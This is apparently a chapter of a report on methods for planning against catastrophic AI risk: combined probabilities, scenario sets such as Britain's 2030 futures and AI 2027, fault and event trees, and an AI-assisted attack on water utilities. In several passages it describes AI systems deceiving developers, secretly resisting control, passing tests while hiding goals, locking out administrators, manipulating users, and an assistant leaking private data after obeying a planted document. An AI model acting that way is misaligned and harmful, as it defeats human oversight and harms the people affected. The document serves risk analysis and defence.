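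Officials can also take the search for side effects too far. Anyone can imagine a way for almost any safety measure to backfire, and an official who takes every such story seriously will never act. Anyone who claims that a measure would increase another danger should therefore have to explain the steps by which that would happen, just as anyone who proposes a measure should have to explain how it would work.

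### When the total does not move

Return to the government with three possible catastrophes. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance of avoiding all three:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97) = 0.097, or 9.7 per cent

Now suppose the government merges its AI companies into one project. With less pressure to race, the project has more time for safety, and the chance of losing control falls from 5 to 3 per cent. But its leaders now control the only advanced AI in the country, so the chance of a seizure of power rises from 3 to 5 per cent. Because the two numbers have swapped, the total is still 9.7 per cent.

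The government then adds a check on the leaders, such as giving independent inspectors the right to examine the project's models for hidden loyalties to whoever runs it. If this returns the chance of a seizure of power to 3 per cent, the total falls to 1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.97), or 7.8 per cent.

| Policy | Pandemic | Loss of control | Seizure of power | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 2% | 5% | 3% | 9.7% |
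| One project | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9.7% |
| One project with a check | 2% | 3% | 3% | 7.8% |

The merger leaves the total in the last column unchanged, so if the three catastrophes are equally bad, the merger alone is not worth the trouble. But someone who saw only that column could not tell that a check on the leaders would make the merger worthwhile. The total also counts a pandemic, which ends, the same as a dictatorship, which might not. A government that feared permanent dictatorship most would reject the merger without the check.

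Planning by pathway can also hide the trade-off. If the government gave each danger to a separate team, the team working on loss of control would report a success because its risk estimate fell by two-fifths. The team responsible for seizures of power might not learn about the merger until it was too late to change the design. To avoid this, someone has to assess how every measure affects every pathway, and the total risk is a useful check on the result.

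This is why the fifth premise needs qualifying. The objection is only to giving a planner the total alone, because a planner who also has a full list like Kaplan and Garrick's, and knows how the scenarios are related, can see the trade-off too.

### When the pathways are correlated

The calculation assumed that one catastrophe happening would not change the chance of the others. If no two could happen together, the total would be the sum of the three probabilities, which is 10 per cent with separate companies, 10 per cent with one project, and 8 per cent with the check. If they overlapped as much as possible, so that the less likely ones happened only alongside the most likely one, the total would be the largest of the three probabilities, which is 5, 5 and 3 per cent respectively. At both extremes, the merger leaves the total unchanged and the check lowers it.

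But the merger might also change how the catastrophes are related. People plotting to seize power might give an AI far more authority than usual, because they could not trust other people to help them. Suppose that, in the single project, this became the only way to lose control of an AI. The entire 3 per cent chance of losing control would then fall within the 5 per cent chance of a seizure of power. The total would drop from 9.7 to 6.9 per cent, even though no catastrophe had become less likely than in the second row of the table. The total would drop because two of them had become more likely to happen together, which could well be worse.

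One catastrophe can also cause another. A pandemic might lead a government to take emergency powers and never give them up. If a pandemic raised the chance of a seizure of power to 30 per cent, then 0.6 of the original 3 percentage points would come from futures with a pandemic (0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006). Spending on vaccines would then also give some protection against dictatorship, and a planner who treated the dangers as independent would undervalue that spending. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to leave out such dependencies.

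### Measures that reduce many dangers at once

The dangers are often correlated because they share a cause, such as AI progress too fast for anyone to keep up with. The main objection to planning by named pathway is therefore that tracing each chain of events is unnecessary if slowing AI development would make everything safer. The same might apply to securing models against theft, since a stolen model could be used for almost anything.

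The arithmetic supports the objectors. If slowing development cut each of the three probabilities by a fifth, the total would fall from 9.7 to 7.8 per cent. That is as good as the merger with its check, and it takes much less analysis because nobody would need to know which catastrophe was the most likely. A company would also be foolish to wait for a detailed account of what thieves might do before securing its models.

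A measure may not help equally on every pathway. Better security makes a model harder for criminals to steal, but it doesn't stop paying customers from misusing it. It could also help a company's own leaders seize power, since nobody else would have a comparable model. Forethought expects that the stronger security of a single project would do more to keep models from less capable groups than from China, which is among the most capable attackers and would have a stronger motive to try.

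Slowing down has similar complications. In January 2026 Amodei called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. By November he wanted companies to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, though he still opposed stopping. By then Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives the two main purposes as protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and improving its *alignment*, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. So even this broad measure targeted particular links. The announcement also states that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which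 limits how far they can slow down alone before the danger of being overtaken grows.

How much time a slowdown gains depends on what slows down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compared several options in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). According to the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors. If companies applied such a wait to every improved model from January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. These estimates are very uncertain, but the difference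 plausibly arises because a waiting period interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development, which a pause in pretraining mostly does not do.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Even then, the extra time would help only if people used it well. Researchers might finish testing a model in two months, but a government would need much longer to build a vaccine factory or pass a law against the private use of AI for a coup. It would have to start on both before the slowdown ended.

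## Scenarios that describe whole futures

A plan for one chain of events has to work in whatever world exists when those events begin. Suppose a government intends to stop AI-assisted attacks on water companies by asking the model's developer to close the attackers' accounts. This works if a few companies run all the best models on their own computers, but not if anyone can download a model that is almost as good, because the attackers then have no account to close. Planners write sets of whole futures to find such weaknesses early.

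Planners who write scenarios of whole futures usually work in five steps. They choose the *critical uncertainties*, which are factors that matter greatly and could turn out in very different ways. They define two extremes for each one. They then combine the extremes in every possible way, discard the combinations that make no sense, and write a narrative for each future they keep.

### The two-by-two grid

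Planners get four futures from two uncertainties with two extremes each, and draw them as the corners of a square. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the pace of AI progress with how ready workers are to use AI. In "Supercharged Progress", AI advances exponentially and most people have the skills to benefit. If AI advanced just as fast but people lacked the skills, companies might find it easier to replace staff than to retrain them.

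A ministry can discuss four futures in an afternoon, and its staff will remember them. But the grid works only if the two uncertainties can vary independently. If a planner combined fast or slow AI progress with high or low spending on computer chips, two of the four futures would be unlikely, since progress and spending tend to rise together. The grid also leaves out everything that is not on its axes. For example, a grid of AI progress and workers' skills does not distinguish a world in which AI does what people intend from one in which it does not.

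### Combining many uncertainties

*General morphological analysis* is a method for handling more than two uncertainties. Each new uncertainty with two poles doubles the number of combinations, so five give 32 and nine give 512. Planners can't write a story for each of 512 combinations, so they look for pairs of poles that could not occur together. Each such pair rules out a quarter of all the combinations.

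Britain's Government Office for Science used this method in 2023 to prepare for an international summit on AI safety. Its five uncertainties were how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. According to the office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team compared each pole with every other and discarded the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13 of the 32. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

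The vote selected the five most useful futures, not the five most likely. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which presents the original set, also explains that the team deliberately left out largely benign futures. Readers therefore can't infer how likely trouble is from the fact that all five futures are troubling.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, used a similar method for *The future of AI*, published in July 2025. It listed 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster, which gave 512 combinations. CFG then ruled out the 128 combinations in which America and China were in an AI arms race without that speed-up in research.

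Some contradictions appear only when planners compare three answers. Suppose one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest, America is less than a year ahead of China, and there is no international agreement on AI safety. Any two of these can be true at once. But if the leading developer is an American company, America must be at least a year ahead of China. CFG thought the first two could both be true only if an international agreement coordinated AI development, so it discarded the combination of all three.

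CFG discarded other futures for reasons that had little to do with logic. It left out those in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Its rule about arms races is also debatable. Governments can race because they expect a technology to become decisive, even if it isn't yet.

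CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, revised them with the help of 20 experts, and published five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings. In Plateau, a shortage of good data slows progress until a leading company gambles on one last enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people make good use of the cheap AI they already have. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards. CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it.

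Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, started with far more combinations. They used 14 uncertainties, four with four possible values and ten with three, which gives

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

Looking at pairs makes even this manageable, because there are only 981 pairs of values from different uncertainties. The researchers collected 79 surveys that scored how likely each value was and 42 that scored how much impact it would have. They averaged the scores for each pair, and an algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores. The user chooses the number of groups. The researchers ended up with four scenarios, which they called "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

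The result is less objective than it might seem from the large starting number. Respondents gave a likelihood score of 42 per cent to general AI arriving within 20 years, 66 per cent to it arriving in 20 to 40 years, and 43 per cent to it taking longer. Kilian and colleagues had told people to judge each value separately, and the scores add up to 151 per cent, so they cannot be probabilities. Grouping developments by score also has a weakness, because two developments can be equally likely and equally harmful without belonging in the same future. The researchers still had to decide how to turn each group into a story.

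Most planners end up with a handful of futures, however many combinations they start from. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019), a paper on routes to human-level AI, reports that traditional methods typically produce two to eight. It also describes workshops in which about 20 people link 30 to 50 scenarios in a diagram of causes. Such diagrams are better for studying how developments affect one another than for testing a policy in each future.

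### Britain's five futures for 2030

The British government published its updated set of scenarios in June 2026. The team treated job losses and the use of AI as separate uncertainties, which brought the total to six, and scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all of them.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
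| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and organisations limit what they let AI do, so AI has less effect than people expected. Progress is just as slow in Open Frontier, but downloadable models nearly match the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

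In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of the work of a remote office worker, but people still supervise it, many new jobs appear, and allied countries share safety standards. In Transformation Economy, AI has the same ability, but companies use it to replace their staff, unemployment rises to recession levels, and most of the profits leave Britain. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, America and China are in an arms race, and the leading AI system secretly works to resist human control.

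The two pairs of scenarios with equal capability show why the speed of progress is not enough to plan by. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) varied only what AI can do. In their four trajectories, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They rated AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and added two variants of each trajectory, such as a "forgetful" AI that does professional work well but learns little from experience. They found too little evidence to rule out any of the four and assigned no probabilities. A ministry can learn from the paper what AI might be able to do in 2030, but has to work out for itself who would control it and what would happen to jobs.

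Such scenarios also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their stalled future, AI in 2030 is still roughly as capable as it was then. AI has since improved, so a stall that began now would leave more capable systems than they described. In the British set, even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of mid-2026.

The British set has gaps too. Its only scenario with the most capable AI also has the worst security, so officials cannot use the set to examine how a policy would work if superhuman AI were safe. The 2023 set had a scenario, "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", that scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety, and another in which very capable AI was little used. The Government Office for Science accepts that the latter could still happen, since laws or public distrust might keep people from using AI, but none of the new scenarios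 covers it.

### Testing a policy in each future

The team gave no likelihoods. It assumed that the British government would do nothing new in response to AI, though it knew this was implausible, because a scenario that already included a policy would be a poor test of that policy or its alternatives.

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. In *stress-testing*, they examine how a policy would perform in each scenario. In the third, they add a shock, such as the failure of a safety test that everyone relied on, and ask whether their plans would still work.

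Officials could stress-test, for example, a British law requiring developers to let government experts test their most capable models before release. In Augmented Growth the law would fit well with allies' shared standards. In Open Frontier a foreign developer could ignore it and put a model online, where anyone in Britain could download it. In Transformation Economy two American companies supply most users, and they could threaten to withhold their models from Britain. In Take-Off the law might do harm, because a system that hides its goals could pass the tests and leave ministers falsely reassured. In Slow Burn the law would face little strain, so officials who had planned only for that future would probably be satisfied with it.

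The test gives officials reasons to add to the law. They could strengthen the defences of hospitals and power companies, which would help in all five futures, and agree on common rules with other countries before Britain loses its influence. But the scenarios cannot show whether Open Frontier is likely enough to justify spending billions on those defences.

The choice of futures can also weaken a test. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set, it treated highly capable AI as certain and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It examined what each would mean for patients, staff and the care system, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check the results. This was a reasonable way to study the largest changes, but it left out both futures in which progress slows. Those futures would cause the most trouble for a hospital that had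 stopped training radiologists because it expected AI to replace them.

### A single detailed story: *AI 2027*

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an imaginary American company, OpenBrain. The company's AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027, takes over AI research, and leads to superintelligence by the end of the year. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that the AI is deceiving them, but China is only months behind. In one ending, the company races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a safer system, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The first ending makes the story a named pathway, though the story also describes much of the world around it.

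The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and, in 2021, written a similar story about the years to 2026. He and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They added the second ending to show how things could go better. Vice President JD Vance read the story, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

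Unlike the British team's scenarios, AI 2027 was presented as a best guess about the future, so it is partly a forecast that people can check. It predicted that the best coding agents would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software test, by mid-2025. The best models scored about 75 per cent that August. In early 2026 the authors compared their figures for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had gone at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted speed, though most of their descriptions of the wider world were on schedule. At that speed, the progress predicted for the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would take about 49 months, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

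The predictions for 2026 have a mixed record so far. In the story, AI transforms programming that year, and by June the British government considered that this had happened. The story also has China starting to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, which in the British scenarios is only a possibility by 2030. The boldest predictions are for 2027. In November 2026 Amodei wrote, in a passage Lifland quotes, that AI could not yet build its successors without people but might soon.

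When the authors published their first scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave a 50 per cent chance, were somewhat later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the medians had since moved towards 2030. In July 2026 the group published a second long scenario, in which America and China slow AI down and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This scenario is a recommendation, so it is close to backcasting.

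Critics of *AI 2027* object that a story can be unlikely even when each step in it is plausible. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With twenty steps, it is about 12 per cent. Yet people tend to find a story more convincing when it has more detail. Defenders reply that critics of a detailed story have to name the step they doubt, which is harder to do when they are given only a probability of catastrophe. Both are right, but the objection matters most to readers who treat the story as a forecast. A company could use the story to test its security even if the chance of that exact sequence were close to zero.

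The blogger titotal attacked the mathematics behind the dates. One version of the authors' model assumed that the length of the tasks AI can complete would keep doubling, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together add only a limited amount of time:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

With a first doubling of four and a half months, AI could complete tasks of any length within 45 months, however short the tasks it could complete at the start. Much of the result therefore came from the assumption, though readers might have credited it to data. The authors corrected some mistakes and later replaced the model.

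Another complaint is that the two endings, a race and a slowdown, encouraged readers to pick a side. A third ending about a different question, such as who controls AI that works as intended, might have led more readers to think through what would happen next.

### Putting a number on a delay

The group's newer model can estimate what a particular policy would achieve, which the British scenarios cannot. It produced the estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay gains only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for AI research. The group's model predicts that continuing this practice as AI progress accelerated would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

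In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate when superintelligence (ASI) would arrive. They found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has argued could greatly reduce the danger.

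The two analyses use the same model, so any mistakes in it will affect both, and neither confirms the other. The figure of 126 days also looks more precise than anyone's knowledge of how AI will speed up its own development can justify. The comparison between policies is still useful. A short wait will not gain much time if researchers can switch to an AI model that is nearly as good, and someone who disagrees can say which assumption is wrong.

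### Who acts in a crisis

Scenarios of whole futures are much less useful to the people who would have to respond to a disaster. In Open Frontier, AI systems that have escaped human control cause service outages, and hostile states disrupt critical infrastructure. The narrative does not include a duty officer who takes the first call, a minister with the power to shut down a data centre, or a way for hospitals to communicate if their network fails. Adding them would have meant describing the government's response, which the team had chosen to leave out.

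*AI 2027* comes closer, because in it a small committee has to decide whether OpenBrain will stop using an AI it no longer trusts. But a British health official who read it would still not learn what to do. Officials can address this by setting a particular crisis in one of the British futures.

A ministry worried about attacks on its water supply could start with Open Frontier, where it cannot count on a developer to close the attackers' accounts. It would then have to trace how attackers might get from a downloaded model to the controls of a pumping station, and find where its own staff or the water company could stop them.

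## Tracing one pathway from cause to catastrophe

A ministry can trace such an attack backward from a city without water to what must have gone wrong, or forward from a break-in to what might happen next. Nuclear engineers do both, and call the backward diagrams fault trees and the forward ones event trees.

### Working backwards from the disaster

A *fault tree* begins with the disaster, called the top event. Under it, analysts write the failures that would directly produce it, then the causes of each failure, until they reach causes simple enough to estimate or fix. They connect each event to its causes with a gate. An AND gate means all the causes must be present, and an OR gate means any one is enough.

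Suppose the top event is a city going without safe water for a week. Attackers would have to stop the pumps, staff would have to fail to run them by hand, and emergency deliveries would have to fall short. These three go under an AND gate. The attackers could reach the pumps through the water company's own network or through a supplier's, so the two routes go under an OR gate:

no water for a week = (own network OR supplier) AND manual running fails AND deliveries fall short

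A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. Touzet and colleagues recommend estimating and tackling these first. The water tree has two, one for each route, and both include the failure of manual running. A company that could always run its pumps by hand would therefore avoid this disaster whichever route the attackers took. If it secured only its own network, they could still get in through the supplier.

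When failures are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they subtract from 1 the chance that none of the failures happens. Suppose that each year attackers have a 3 per cent chance of reaching the pumps through the company's network and a 2 per cent chance through the supplier's. Manual running fails 20 per cent of the time and deliveries fall short 10 per cent of the time. These numbers, like all those in the water example, are invented. The annual chance of the top event is

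[1 − (0.97 × 0.98)] × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

But failures often share a cause. Suppose deliveries fell short only when the telephones were down, and staff could not run the pumps by hand without telephones. The last two failures would then coincide 10 per cent of the time instead of 2 per cent, making the disaster five times as likely.

### Working forwards from the break-in

An *event tree* begins with one event and follows it through time. At each barrier the tree splits into two branches, one where the barrier works and one where it fails. Suppose attackers have a 20 per cent chance each year of getting into the water company's systems, directly or through its supplier. In 25 per cent of cases, the company fails to remove them before they reach the pumps. The other two barriers fail as often as before.

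| How the attack ends | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| The company removes the attackers in time | 0.20 × 0.75 | 15% |
| The pumps stop, but staff run them by hand | 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 | 4% |
| The water stops, but deliveries are sufficient | 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.9% |
| The city has no safe water for a week | 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.1% |

Each row pairs a scenario with a probability, so an event tree is one way to produce the list that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. The tree also shows what evidence to collect. On these figures, the company should expect to remove attackers early 150 times for every disaster. If it finds instead that half of all intruders reach the pumps, it will know long before the city runs out of water that its estimates are too optimistic.

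Analysts can also combine the two kinds of tree in a bow-tie diagram, with a fault tree to the left of a critical event and an event tree to the right. Touzet and colleagues sketch one in which the critical event is people losing control of a powerful AI agent. The causes on the left include an AI that deceives its developers, and the barriers include tests for abnormal behaviour. On the right, the AI acquires resources and pursues its own goals, and the barriers include a coordinated international shutdown.

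### How an error carries through

The last row of the event tree is a chain of conditional probabilities:

P(disaster) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Here A is the break-in, and B, C and D are the failures of the three barriers. An error in any one estimate makes the result wrong by the same factor. If manual running fails 60 per cent of the time instead of 20, the disaster is three times as likely, at 0.3 per cent a year. If all four estimates are half what they should be, the true figure is 16 times as high, at 1.6 per cent. Independent errors partly cancel out, so four estimates that are each typically wrong by a factor of two give a result that is typically wrong by a factor of about four.

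The word "given" matters because the intruders who reach the pumps may be more skilled than the average intruder. Suppose a fifth of all intruders are skilled, and the company fails to stop 75 per cent of them but only 12.5 per cent of the others, which gives the average of 25 per cent. Three-fifths of the intruders who reach the pumps are then skilled. Suppose too that manual running fails against 60 per cent of skilled attackers and 10 per cent of the rest. The average failure rate is 20 per cent across all intruders, as in the table, but 40 per cent across those who reach the pumps. The analyst should have used the second figure, which doubles the estimated chance of disaster.

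Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker whose first hundred attempts fail will use what they learned on the next one, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of eventual success.

### Pathway models for AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew fault trees for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Their catastrophe requires six conditions:

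- Such an AI is possible.
- Someone builds the "seed" AI that starts the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Removing any one condition would prevent the catastrophe, so the tree shows where each safety measure would help. For example, review boards for risky research could stop someone from building the seed. Barrett and Baum also included "other" branches for possibilities they had not identified.

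Barrett and Baum did not always know which gate to draw, so at some points they wrote "AND/OR?". They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else. One might be enough, or all four might be necessary. They assigned no probabilities, but if each measure had a 20 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the overall chance of failure would be 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴) if one working measure were enough and 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴) if all four had to work. Experts who agreed on every probability could therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 370 because of this one gate.

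Analysts can combine the failure rates of a nuclear power station's pumps, valves and other parts. A neural network does not divide neatly into such parts, and an advanced AI might find a way to cause harm that nobody has foreseen. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) therefore go through a list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and means of access to the world. They imagine each in turn at its highest plausible level while the rest stay fixed, and look for harms that would become possible.

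They then trace the pathway in both directions. One of their examples begins with an AI assistant that consults outside documents. Someone plants a misleading document, the system stores it, and the assistant later follows it during routine work and sends private data to an outsider. The chain runs from a feature of the system, through a hazard and intermediate steps, to a harm to people.

Touzet and colleagues report that Wisakanto's team estimates the likelihood of misuse by multiplying three probabilities: that an AI has a dangerous ability, that someone misuses the ability if it exists, and that harm follows if it is misused. The team uses broad bands, such as powers of ten, because there is too little history for precise figures. Its workbook then combines the pathways into a report card with overall estimates. An organisation can therefore plan for individual pathways and also use them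 to calculate an aggregate risk level.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a simpler scheme of hazard, event and consequence. In its cyber pathway, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequence is damage to infrastructure or supply chains. Planners can limit the model's abilities, strengthen defences, or reduce the damage once an attack succeeds. The paper gives one example pathway for each danger and does not estimate probabilities.

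Such work is still fragmentary. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks, and often omit part of the chain from hazard to harm. Most measurements cover what a model can do, which is only the beginning of that chain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, similarly concludes that earlier studies of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use directly for setting priorities or comparing policies.

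### The main classes of pathway

Most of the catastrophic pathways that planners use for AI belong to one of four classes.

In **biological misuse**, someone uses AI to help make and release a dangerous organism. Chin thought in September 2025 that AI would mainly make existing steps easier rather than reveal new ones, and he noted that studies disagreed about how much language models helped. He compared this pathway to the American anthrax attacks of 2001, which killed five people. The perpetrator had expert knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment, and the worry is that AI could let people with less of both carry out such attacks. Developers can restrict what their models will do, and health services can detect outbreaks early and limit their spread.

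**Cyber misuse** can happen entirely on computers, and the harm depends on the target. The same intrusion might expose a shop's customer records or stop a hospital's equipment. Chin compares it to Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that reportedly disabled about 1,000 Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

**Loss of control** means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is hard or impossible. Chin distinguishes between sudden and gradual loss. In a sudden loss, one very capable AI acts against people's interests before they can stop it. He notes that writers on this danger seldom describe the physical steps, because they regard catastrophe as the default result of building such an AI. Nearly all of his barriers therefore come early, such as halting development. In a gradual loss, companies and governments hand over so much work to AI that people lose their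 incomes and influence. No single event marks the loss, and the AI's abilities are mostly welcome, so the barriers come later and include protecting people's livelihoods.

**Power concentration** gets much less attention in Chin's study, which mentions AI-enabled surveillance by authoritarian regimes only in passing. A pathway might begin with a few leaders who have sole use of the most capable AI. They use it to replace the officials and soldiers who might have refused their orders, which leaves courts and parliaments with nobody to enforce their decisions. Chin uses the Chilean coup of 1973 to illustrate a sudden loss of control by an AI, but the coup fits this class better because the government's own armed forces carried it out. The most important barriers concern who may use a model and who can inspect that use.

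### Twelve loss-of-control scenarios

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) examines what writers have in mind when they warn of losing control of AI. The team, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched 130 works for detailed stories or logical arguments about how an AI could cause some outcome, and kept those that met at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. That left 40 scenarios. The team could estimate the economic damage for only 12 of them, which they called "concrete".

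Four of the 12 scenarios, including *AI 2027*, end in human extinction. Two describe engineered pandemics, and two describe the disruption of critical infrastructure. The others involve war, economic disruption, a cybersecurity incident and the manipulation of people. In one infrastructure scenario, an AI that protects computer networks starts treating human administrators as a threat and locks them out, and operations at hospitals and ports slow drastically. In the manipulation scenario, an AI email assistant gradually makes its users anxious and distrustful.

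Stix and colleagues class the four extinction scenarios as "strict" loss of control and the other eight as "bounded", meaning very damaging but possible to contain. The bounded scenarios are more useful to planners because a government would still exist and could still do something in response.

The catalogue records what people have written about, so its counts are not evidence of likelihood. Half the scenarios come from two publications. Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented because its harm is unusually easy to calculate. Their test of concreteness applies to a scenario's ending, so a scenario can pass without a clear chain of causes. The damage estimates are also rough. For the AI that locks out administrators, the team imagined two past hurricanes striking the whole United States and estimated between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion in damage.

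### An attack on essential services

Cyber misuse has the most recent evidence, so it is the best class for a full example. In this pathway, criminals or a hostile state use AI agents to attack an essential service, such as water or electricity, and the outage lasts long enough to kill people.

| Stage | Barriers | Owners of the barriers | Evidence by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attackers obtain a capable model and attack software | Checks on customers, action against illegal resellers | AI developers, police | Observed |
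| 2. AI agents search many organisations for weaknesses | Prompt security updates, fewer systems exposed to the internet | Each organisation, software makers | Observed |
| 3. Attackers get into a network | Strong login controls, constant monitoring | Each organisation's security staff | Observed |
| 4. They reach the systems that run the service | Separation from office networks | The utility, its regulator | Attacks on infrastructure forecast within two years |
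| 5. The service stops | Manual running, tested backups | The utility | Some downtime, of unclear severity |
| 6. The stoppage outlasts emergency supplies | Stored supplies, help from other regions | Local and national government | Not reported |

Most of the evidence for the first three stages comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published a warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen this rise in several sectors since September. Attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports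 that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. Downtime is weak evidence for stage 5 because it can mean anything from an unavailable website to a stopped pump.

In November, the NCSC said in *Cyber chief* that it expected AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Attackers who get into a water company may still be unable to reach its pumps. But AI-assisted attacks have been rising since September, so British utilities would be unwise to assume they have two years to prepare.

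Evidence about a stage can also arrive late. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that companies were discovering far more weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen more of them being exploited. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in attacks had begun in September. An organisation that waits for official confirmation of one stage before strengthening the next barrier may lose months.

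The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency rather than change their goals. This increase could still make a disaster much more likely. In the water example, each break-in has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in disaster (0.25 × 0.20 × 0.10). If attackers broke in twice a year instead of once every five years, the annual chance of disaster would rise tenfold, to about 1 per cent, even if every barrier worked as well as before. Faster attacks would probably also weaken the barriers, since staff would have less time to notice an intruder.

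Listing who owns each barrier shows where nobody can act. If the attackers use a downloaded model, the first barrier is missing, and the water company has to rely on the later ones. But the company cannot store emergency supplies for a whole region, so the government has to decide whether to pay for them before it knows whether the company's defences will hold.

### How much detail a pathway needs

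The scenario "attackers use AI to disrupt essential services" is too broad for anyone to act on. A script in which a named gang enters a particular town's water company through one program on a winter night gives clear instructions, but it will almost certainly never happen as written, and staff who rehearse only that script may not recognise an attack that starts differently.

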